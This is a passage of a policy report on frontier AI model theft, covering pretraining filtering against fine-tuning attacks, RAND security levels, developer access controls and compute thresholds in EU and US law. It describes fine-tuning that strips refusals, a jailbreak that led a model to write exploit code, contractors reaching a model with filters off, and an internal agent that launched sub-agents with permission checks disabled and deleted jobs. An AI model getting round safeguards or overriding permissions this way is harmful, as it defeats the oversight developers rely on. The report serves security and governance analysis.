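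Thinking Machines ran a similar but narrower test for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. It fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offer. Thinking Machines concludes that refusals aren't a lasting safeguard for open weights. But it describes training the model only to comply, not to maximise its skill in biology and hacking as OpenAI tried to do, and it gives no scores. The test is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's about what a determined attacker could add.

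Both companies were deciding whether to release a model, so they compared it with what people could already download. That comparison is less reassuring about a theft, because a stolen frontier model may be more capable than any open model even before the thief trains it further, as the cybersecurity results for K3 suggest.

### Can pretraining limit what a thief can elicit?

If fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities that a model already has, a developer could try to keep the dangerous ones out during pretraining. Such a safeguard would be part of the weights, so stolen copies would have it too.

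Mild filtering of pretraining data appears to do little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It had trained o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, without that reduction. After both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A program searched the training documents for technical terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used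 for training.

They tested the models on biology questions that could serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge with the run of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens described above. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

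One of those later safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company that fine-tunes a model for innocent reasons could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but not the effect of filtering.

The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining and cost less than $100, which is little compared with what a company could afford. The experiment is good evidence of what a small group with a modest budget could do, but it doesn't show how well the models would resist an attack costing thousands or millions of dollars.

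Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could look up easily found information without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a model that can combine many papers or spot mistakes in a plan.

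### Stronger filtering, and a challenge to it

Two studies from 2026 looked for more durable methods, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models aren't capable enough to show dangerous abilities directly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

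The factor of 7,000 describes the model's lack of medical knowledge before an attack. Restoring that knowledge was much easier than that factor implies. After filtering, it took 13 times as much fine-tuning as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, whichever method was used. That share fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size.

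Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them against the model. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers brought each model level with an unfiltered one. The results for models with about 1 billion weights were:

| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens |
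|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

Suppression made the attack 20 times as long as filtering alone did, with little loss in the model's other abilities. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But even the longest attack in the table would cost about three cents at the prices used here. If undoing the protection took the same 0.01% of pretraining cost for a model like K2, whose pretraining cost $6.8 million, it would cost about $700. This extrapolates a long way from a small model, but it suggests how much the method would have to improve before it stopped a group with a few thousand dollars.

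The attack may restore less than the table suggests. It stops when the model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and predicting text is easier to relearn than specific facts. This probably explains why document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million on biology questions. Glarou and Jaggi found that the suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered one on medical exam questions after a much longer attack. But by then it was no better protected than a token-filtered model.

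In a third study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering provides this kind of resistance at all. They argue that the amount of information in a model does not determine how fast it can learn. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still respond very differently to further training. They tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models. After a change that took little compute and left its answers the same, the filtered model learned its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one. A similar change slowed the unfiltered model's learning so much that it appeared more resistant than the filtered one.

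Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker can make such changes. Their experiment was short, with three runs of each attack, and the filtered model still did somewhat worse on questions outside its training set. The study therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that filtered models lack the knowledge at first, but it undermines the idea that slow recovery in one test guarantees slow recovery against an attacker who adapts.

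Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on particular experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents, though it acknowledges that a capable model might work out what the developer removed. Developers can filter out less of what a model needs for hacking, because hacking uses the same programming and planning skills that customers pay for. Every developer is trying to fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity.

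Filtered models can still use information supplied to them, which could be an advantage for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and in a separate database, which the model can access only when serving trusted customers. Someone who stole only the weights would then have to find the missing material and know which parts of it mattered. That would hinder a small group without expertise much more than a state with its own scientists and classified data.

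## How well do weight security and access controls hold today?

Developers protect closed models in two ways. Weight security stops people from copying the model. Access controls limit who can use it, and for what, on servers the developer manages. A customer who gets around the access controls can misuse the model until the developer notices and closes the account, but a thief can keep using copied weights indefinitely.

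### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale rates a developer by the strongest attacker it could probably stop from stealing its model weights. Each level adds to the protections of the level below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic passwords, updates and access rules |
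| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good corporate security, including encrypted storage |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, interfaces that prevent copying, checks on staff |
| SL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Encryption even while the model runs, strict control of suppliers |
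| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, special hardware that never releases the weights |

RAND's security levels are cut-off points on a continuum. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Its scores for what each class of attacker can do are rounded averages of expert opinions, so a rating of level 3 is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

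RAND counts at least one and perhaps two cases in which a leading model's weights leaked irretrievably. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders, so the leaks didn't require a break-in.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the newspaper's information to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3, which is well below what is needed against China. Other accounts, such as ynet's *חשש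 בארה"ב* (2026), repeat the Financial Times report, which Reuters could not independently verify.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't see how well a company applies its controls and could rate them too high or too low. But Anthropic's own documents describe almost the same level of protection as RAND's assessments.

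In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its ASL-3 security standard covers non-state attackers and "unsophisticated" insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so the standard leaves out the employees best placed to copy a model. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so by its own description Anthropic falls somewhat short of that level.

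Anthropic's August report keeps the same limits. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

Less public information is available about OpenAI. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) cites a July 2026 break-in in which the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. The break-in supports this conclusion for code and the training methods written into it, but it is weaker evidence about weights, which companies can guard separately.

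Both companies have begun recruiting from US intelligence agencies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

### What Anthropic's security controls do

One of the ten notable controls listed in Anthropic's February report limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which works because weights are so large. At 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection for a data centre, someone could copy a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes per second, the copy would take more than two days, giving security staff much longer to notice it. A 10-megabyte file describing a training recipe would still get out in one second under that cap.

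Several other controls make a stolen password less useful. Anthropic's staff need a physical security key and an approved device that runs only approved software. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations unless they come from approved network locations, and a second employee must agree before anyone gets access to weights. A criminal with one employee's login would have to overcome all of these controls. Two employees working together could satisfy the approval rule, and a state might find an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the controls.

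Outsiders can't tell how completely the controls apply. The August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them and didn't identify which.

Anthropic also has to protect weights in many places, because its main commercial models run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. According to the August report, this problem will probably grow as new data centres open at companies with uneven security. The report also says that tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation make stealing weights more attractive by comparison, because they close easier ways to get a model's abilities.

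AI agents that work inside the company create another insider risk. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so Anthropic learned of the problem only from the deletion. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no record to confirm this. A company that can't see what its agents do on such a cluster would also struggle to detect one copying files, though this incident did not involve theft.

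### How far away is level 5?

Anthropic recommends more security than it has. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for roughly RAND's security level 4 across the industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. The company doesn't promise to reach level 4 on its own, saying that a developer that stopped to do so could lose ground to less careful competitors.

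Anthropic's plan includes "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and the company announced in April 2026 that it had launched them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company's security goals are public targets rather than firm commitments.

Public estimates of what level 5 would take are mostly qualitative. RAND said in 2024 that companies needed to start investing immediately and to invest far more than they were on course to. Anthropic describes its moonshots as a search for "possibly unconventional" methods, which suggests that a developer can't yet buy level 5 or set a reliable date for reaching it.

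The largest developers could probably afford to defend against a level 5 attacker. Such an attacker might spend $1 billion, about 2.5% of Anthropic's compute bill, which was nearly $40 billion a year by the estimate given earlier. Defence may cost more than attack, because a defender has to protect every route while an attacker needs only one. But even $4 billion a year would be about a tenth of that bill.

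Slower research may be a higher price. Rosen says that stronger protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Researchers would then wait longer for approvals and share fewer results. If these measures slow research by a fraction *s*, work that used to take a year takes:

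12 ÷ (1 − *s*) months

A 10% slowdown adds 1.3 months to a year's work, and a 20% slowdown adds 3 months. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. Slowed by 20%, an American developer would lose a lead of that size in just under three years if its rivals kept their pace.

A theft could eliminate the same lead in a day. Counting only the lead, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 19 percentage points (1.3 ÷ 7). A 20% slowdown would need a reduction of at least 43 points. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable estimate of either the slowdown or the chance of theft. They leave out the harm a thief could do with the model, which would justify a larger slowdown.

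Harjas makes the related argument that American developers shouldn't push the frontier until they can stop state hackers, because a lead that a rival can steal won't give them time to work on safety. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require stronger security at the laboratories. If the requirement applied to all of them, no American company would fall behind the others by complying, but they would still be competing with foreign developers that don't have to comply.

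### Checks, filters and trusted users

Access controls start with checks on the customer. Anthropic exempts some users from its misuse filters, for example so they can do legitimate work on dangerous biology. In 2025, it said that it vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its own systems.

Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests, has stricter access requirements. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work inside an approved network. Anthropic accepted less oversight in exchange, and its February report says it did not monitor how these customers used the model.

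Misuse filters are separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable has broader filters and is open to the public, while Mythos is available by invitation. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos.

Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can recognise a harmful project, such as an attack on a computer network or work on a biological weapon, when it is spread over many innocent-looking requests.

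There is some evidence that these filters work. All the malicious cyber operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse used the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none used Fable or Mythos. But the report covers nine months, and Fable was public for less than three of them. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it detected.

Developers can also limit which models customers may fine-tune, since fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the weights stay on the developer's servers. In February 2026, Haiku 4.5 was the strongest model that Anthropic offered in a fine-tuned version, apart from Claude Gov. The company's best model at the time, Opus 4.6, was not offered this way.

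The strictest access control is not to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for its own coding and data generation, and that OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers and means fewer places hold the weights, but anyone who breaks in can still steal them.

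### Mythos Preview and the contractors

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations used the model to find flaws in important software before attackers could. They found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

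Outsiders gained access to the model on the first day. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum got access through one member who worked for an outside contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. They guessed the model's location, and Fortune (2026) adds that they based the guess on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training work. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, which is hard to check from the outside.

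Anthropic's August report probably describes the same incident, but gives a different account of how it happened. According to the report, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, with its biological filters off, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

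The quick shutdown was possible because the model had stayed on servers that Anthropic could control. A group that had copied the weights would still have them. But the case also shows that even a short list of approved organisations can cover many people. Each partner or supplier has its own staff, accounts and software, and a weakness in any of them can give access to people who were never approved.

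A second failure lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters for about 50,000 workers at outside vendors who rated or tested Anthropic's models. They had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months.

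Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors, and says that many of them couldn't have screened out someone trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It later used another model to search the transcripts, and 1,197 were flagged as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which was probably luck. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now considered other failures of this kind more likely.

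### The June 2026 order

Governments can impose access controls too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

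The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the flaws minor and says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without that trick. Before Fable's release, testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, so it also uses monitoring to catch what its filters miss.

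Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government never published the order, which makes its reasoning hard to judge. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law because it restricted the use of a model rather than the transfer of technology.

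The restrictions lasted 18 days. The government first let trusted American organisations use Mythos again. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method described in the Amazon report, and Fable now passes blocked requests to an Opus model. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

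In the same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2, which no US order could recall. GLM-5.2 could not fully replace the suspended models, since even the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done better on the long network attack. But anyone could download it, while security teams that relied on Fable had lost access.

The order cut off two hosted models within hours. It did little about abilities that other models already had, and Anthropic says the abilities in the Amazon report were of this kind. The case for such an order is strongest when a hosted model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can.

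### Which controls survive a theft?

Most access controls depend on the model running on the developer's servers, so they no longer restrict someone who has a copy of the weights.

| Control | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|
| Identity checks, user tiers and bans | End for the thief, who needs no account |
| Filters, monitoring and data retention | End for the thief |
| Limits on fine-tuning services | End for the thief, who can train the copy directly |
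| Trained refusals | Last until the thief removes them, which is cheap |
| Removal of dangerous material before pretraining | Stays in the copy, but further training can weaken it |
| Limits on chip sales | Still restrict large-scale use |
| Cloud companies' customer checks | Still apply if the thief rents chips |
| Security of later versions | Continues if the developer closes the route the thief used |
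| Secrecy of post-training methods | Continues unless the thief took those too |

How well access controls hold after a theft depends on whether the thief shares the weights. If a state steals a model and keeps it for its own intelligence service, everyone else is still subject to the developer's filters and account checks. If the thief publishes the weights, those controls lose most of their value for that model, because anyone they stop can download a copy.

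The developer also can't fix weaknesses that people later find in a stolen model's safeguards. Anthropic answered the Amazon report with a new filter in less than three weeks and could apply it to every Fable user at once, but it could not have updated a stolen copy.

A stolen model loses value as newer models come out. If open models take about half a year to match it, the thief has roughly that long to use abilities that others can't download. The thief's advantage over the developer ends sooner if the developer releases a better model. But this helps only if the developer discovers how the theft happened, because a spy who remains inside the network can take the next version as well.

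Keeping post-training methods secret matters most when someone steals a base model, because the thief then has to work out and pay for post-training on their own. If the stolen model has already been post-trained, secrecy only makes a successor harder to build.

Limits on chips and cloud services don't depend on keeping the model secret, but they hinder a thief who wants to run thousands of agents far more than a thief who wants the model for a single harmful task.

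### Base weights, finished weights or training recipes?

A developer with more money for security has to decide which of its secrets to protect better. For each one, the benefit of an extra dollar is roughly:

harm if someone steals it × reduction in the chance of theft per dollar

Finished weights have the clearest claim to protection. Every kind of attacker can use them, including a small group that wants to complete one harmful task. They are also more exposed than the other two assets, because a popular model has to run in many data centres and stay connected to customers. Their size makes them practical to protect, but the benefit is temporary. Once an open model has the same abilities, guarding the old weights achieves little, and the developer has to protect the next model instead.

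The case for base weights as a control point is that a developer can isolate them easily. Customers don't use them, so they don't have to be online all the time, and only the staff who do post-training need access. They can also stay valuable for longer than any one product. Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI built 18 months of models on the same base. A rival company with its own reinforcement learning programme could also build a series of models on a stolen base.

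A thief can further train a finished model, not just a base model, so protecting the base weights brings little benefit while the finished weights are easy to steal. Before spending heavily on more elaborate protection for base weights, developers should keep them on a separate network with few users, which costs relatively little.

Training recipes are worth most to a company or state that already trains large models, because it can reuse them. Suppose a recipe makes training 2.5 times as efficient, the improvement that Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3. A company that would have spent $500 million on a run could get the same result for $200 million. Over two runs it would save $600 million, while stealing the weights of a $500 million model would save it $500 million once.

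Developers in China are short of chips, and such a recipe would have the same effect on their training as 2.5 times as many chips. It would therefore weaken export controls in a way that a single stolen model would not.

An extra dollar spent on security protects a training recipe less than it protects model weights, because employees remember much of the recipe and many methods become public within months. Stricter secrecy mainly delays the spread of methods, and it slows the developer's own researchers. It makes most sense for a small number of recent discoveries that give a large advantage and that few people need to know.

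The Hacktron break-in began with employee accounts and reached internal code, which contains much of a training recipe. Spending on better account security would protect that code and also close one possible route to the weights.

A developer near level 3 should usually spend any additional security money on protecting finished weights. They are the only one of the three that a small group could use immediately, and protecting them moves the company toward the level 4 security that Anthropic recommends. If the main concern is a state with its own AI developers, a company that has already isolated its weights well should spend more on keeping its newest methods secret, because such a state can use them to train a series of models.

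## Where do laws draw the line between training a model and improving it?

Laws can make some of these security measures compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity protection for the most advanced models, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Legislators have mostly chosen which models these duties cover by how much computation went into training them. A company that improves someone else's model may therefore have to comply, depending on which computation the law counts.

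### Why legislators chose computing power

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a model's developer takes on legal duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, sets out the case for using one. Operations can be compared across hardware. Developers estimate the total before training starts, so they know which rules will apply, and outsiders can check it afterwards because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. At Kimi K2's estimated cost per operation, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $23 million in computing, and reaching California's 10²⁶ would cost about $230 million.

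Testing what a model can do would measure danger more directly, but the article lists several practical problems with basing a law on such a test. Developers can't know the result until they have trained the model. Testers use different methods, small changes to a prompt can change the score, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than proving that it has one.

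According to the article, the industry has no standard way to measure training compute. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run. Leaving out the rest made little difference when later training used little compute, but for Cursor's Composer 2.5 it would miss about 85% of the total.

### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually the company that offers it in the EU under its own name, must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release,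 restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. Providers should also include the computation used to generate private training data, even data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Anyone who starts from existing weights must add the computation that produced those weights.

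Providers can leave out evaluations and research that only informs their staff. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and of the teacher model in distillation. Epoch AI criticises omissions like these because both methods can greatly improve a model. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

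The omission is largest for distillation. Suppose a developer trains a model on 400 billion tokens of private answers from a teacher model the size of K2. Generating the answers takes about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU's threshold. The developer has to count that computation, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission repeats this figure in its *General FAQ* and expects such cases to be exceptional. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

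If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. Someone who modifies K2 can make the estimate, because Moonshot has published the number of active weights and training tokens.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. But the relative limit can exempt very large projects. A company that added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a base model trained with 10²⁶ would stay below the one-third limit, even though it had used more computation than Cursor did on Composer 2.5. Another company would become a provider after using 1/200 as much, if it added 10²³ FLOP to a base model trained with 2 × 10²³.

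Cheap modifications fall far below the one-third limit. The small fine-tuning run on Kimi K2.5 that would cost a thief $130 to $320 uses about 1/17,000 of the computation that would make someone a provider. Removing a model's refusals takes even less computation, although it can make the model much more dangerous. The one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a cheap change qualifies, but it would need a way to identify such changes without relying on compute.

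Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention distillation or the computing power used to run the model.

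All developers of frontier models must publish basic information about those models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

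New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under the Act as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, leaving a definition that follows California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

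The distillation clause could have covered a capable model whose own training took far less than 10²⁶ operations. It applied only to large developers. According to Cooley, the original law defined these as developers spending more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Enforcing the clause would have required evidence of which model's answers the developer had used. Anthropic had to trace thousands of fraudulent accounts to find such evidence, and still couldn't measure how much its competitors had gained.

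Without the clause, the American threshold can miss models close to the frontier. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K3 on as much text as K2, the pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with ten times as much text, it would stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so many of the best-known models may not count as frontier models in either state.

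States are still adding rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits and could limit the computing power AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Four senators separately proposed a framework that would require developers to get a licence before deploying models above a compute threshold.

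### Cursor under each rule

Cursor built its Composer models by adding several times the base's training compute to Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 took as much computation as K2, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the totals are:

- Composer 2: 3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Composer 2.5: 3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.15 = 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A third of the base model's training compute is 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor used about 9 times that amount for Composer 2 and 17 times for Composer 2.5, so it would be the provider of both models if it offers them in the EU. This would be true even if Cursor sold them only inside its own coding software, because the Commission treats a model as on the market when its provider builds it into a product.

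Composer 2.5 is also well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, since Cursor has to include the base model's compute in the total. Composer 2 is closer to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its total would be exactly that if the base model made up 30% of its compute instead of 25%. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold.

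| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Distillation | Running the finished model | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | 10²⁵ FLOP in total; one-third of the base for modifiers | Included | Private answers included, teacher's training excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Included | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not covered |
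| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Follows California | Clause removed | Excluded | Not covered |
| Biden's executive order, revoked | 10²⁶ | Included | Teacher's training excluded | Excluded | Would not have been covered |

Composer 2.5 used a fifth of the compute that would make it a frontier model under California and New York law. To reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the same base model, Cursor would have to add about 32 times the compute used to train that base. The model Cursor is now training with SpaceXAI will probably exceed the threshold, because a run with ten times Composer 2.5's total compute would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If SpaceX buys Cursor, SpaceX's revenue will also count towards the $500 million test.

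### No threshold for inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary code in September 2026 and found that none of them bases any obligation on inference compute. The survey didn't cover SB 53, but that law's definition also omits inference compute.

Developers still have duties once people start using a model. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing risks while their models are in use, and California's incident reports cover harm from deployed models. But using more inference compute can't bring a model under either law. Ansari describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that matches one trained with 10²⁶ by making repeated attempts or reasoning for longer. By Ord's exchange rate, this would take roughly 700 times the usual inference compute.

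Ansari cites four ways to avoid a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using extra inference compute. The EU's method of counting inherited weights largely prevents the first three. A threshold for inference would be harder to write, because total inference compute depends on what many users do after release. A popular homework assistant could use far more compute than a criminal looking for software flaws.

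### Rules for systems, companies, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues propose adding rules that don't depend on how a model was trained. One option is to regulate systems built around models. If a coding assistant is much more capable than its base model, the company that sells it could be required to test it and reduce its risks, as model developers do now. The few risky systems would be hard to find among a very large number of harmless ones. A coding assistant like Cursor is easy to find, but a free scaffold on a code-sharing site may not come from a company.

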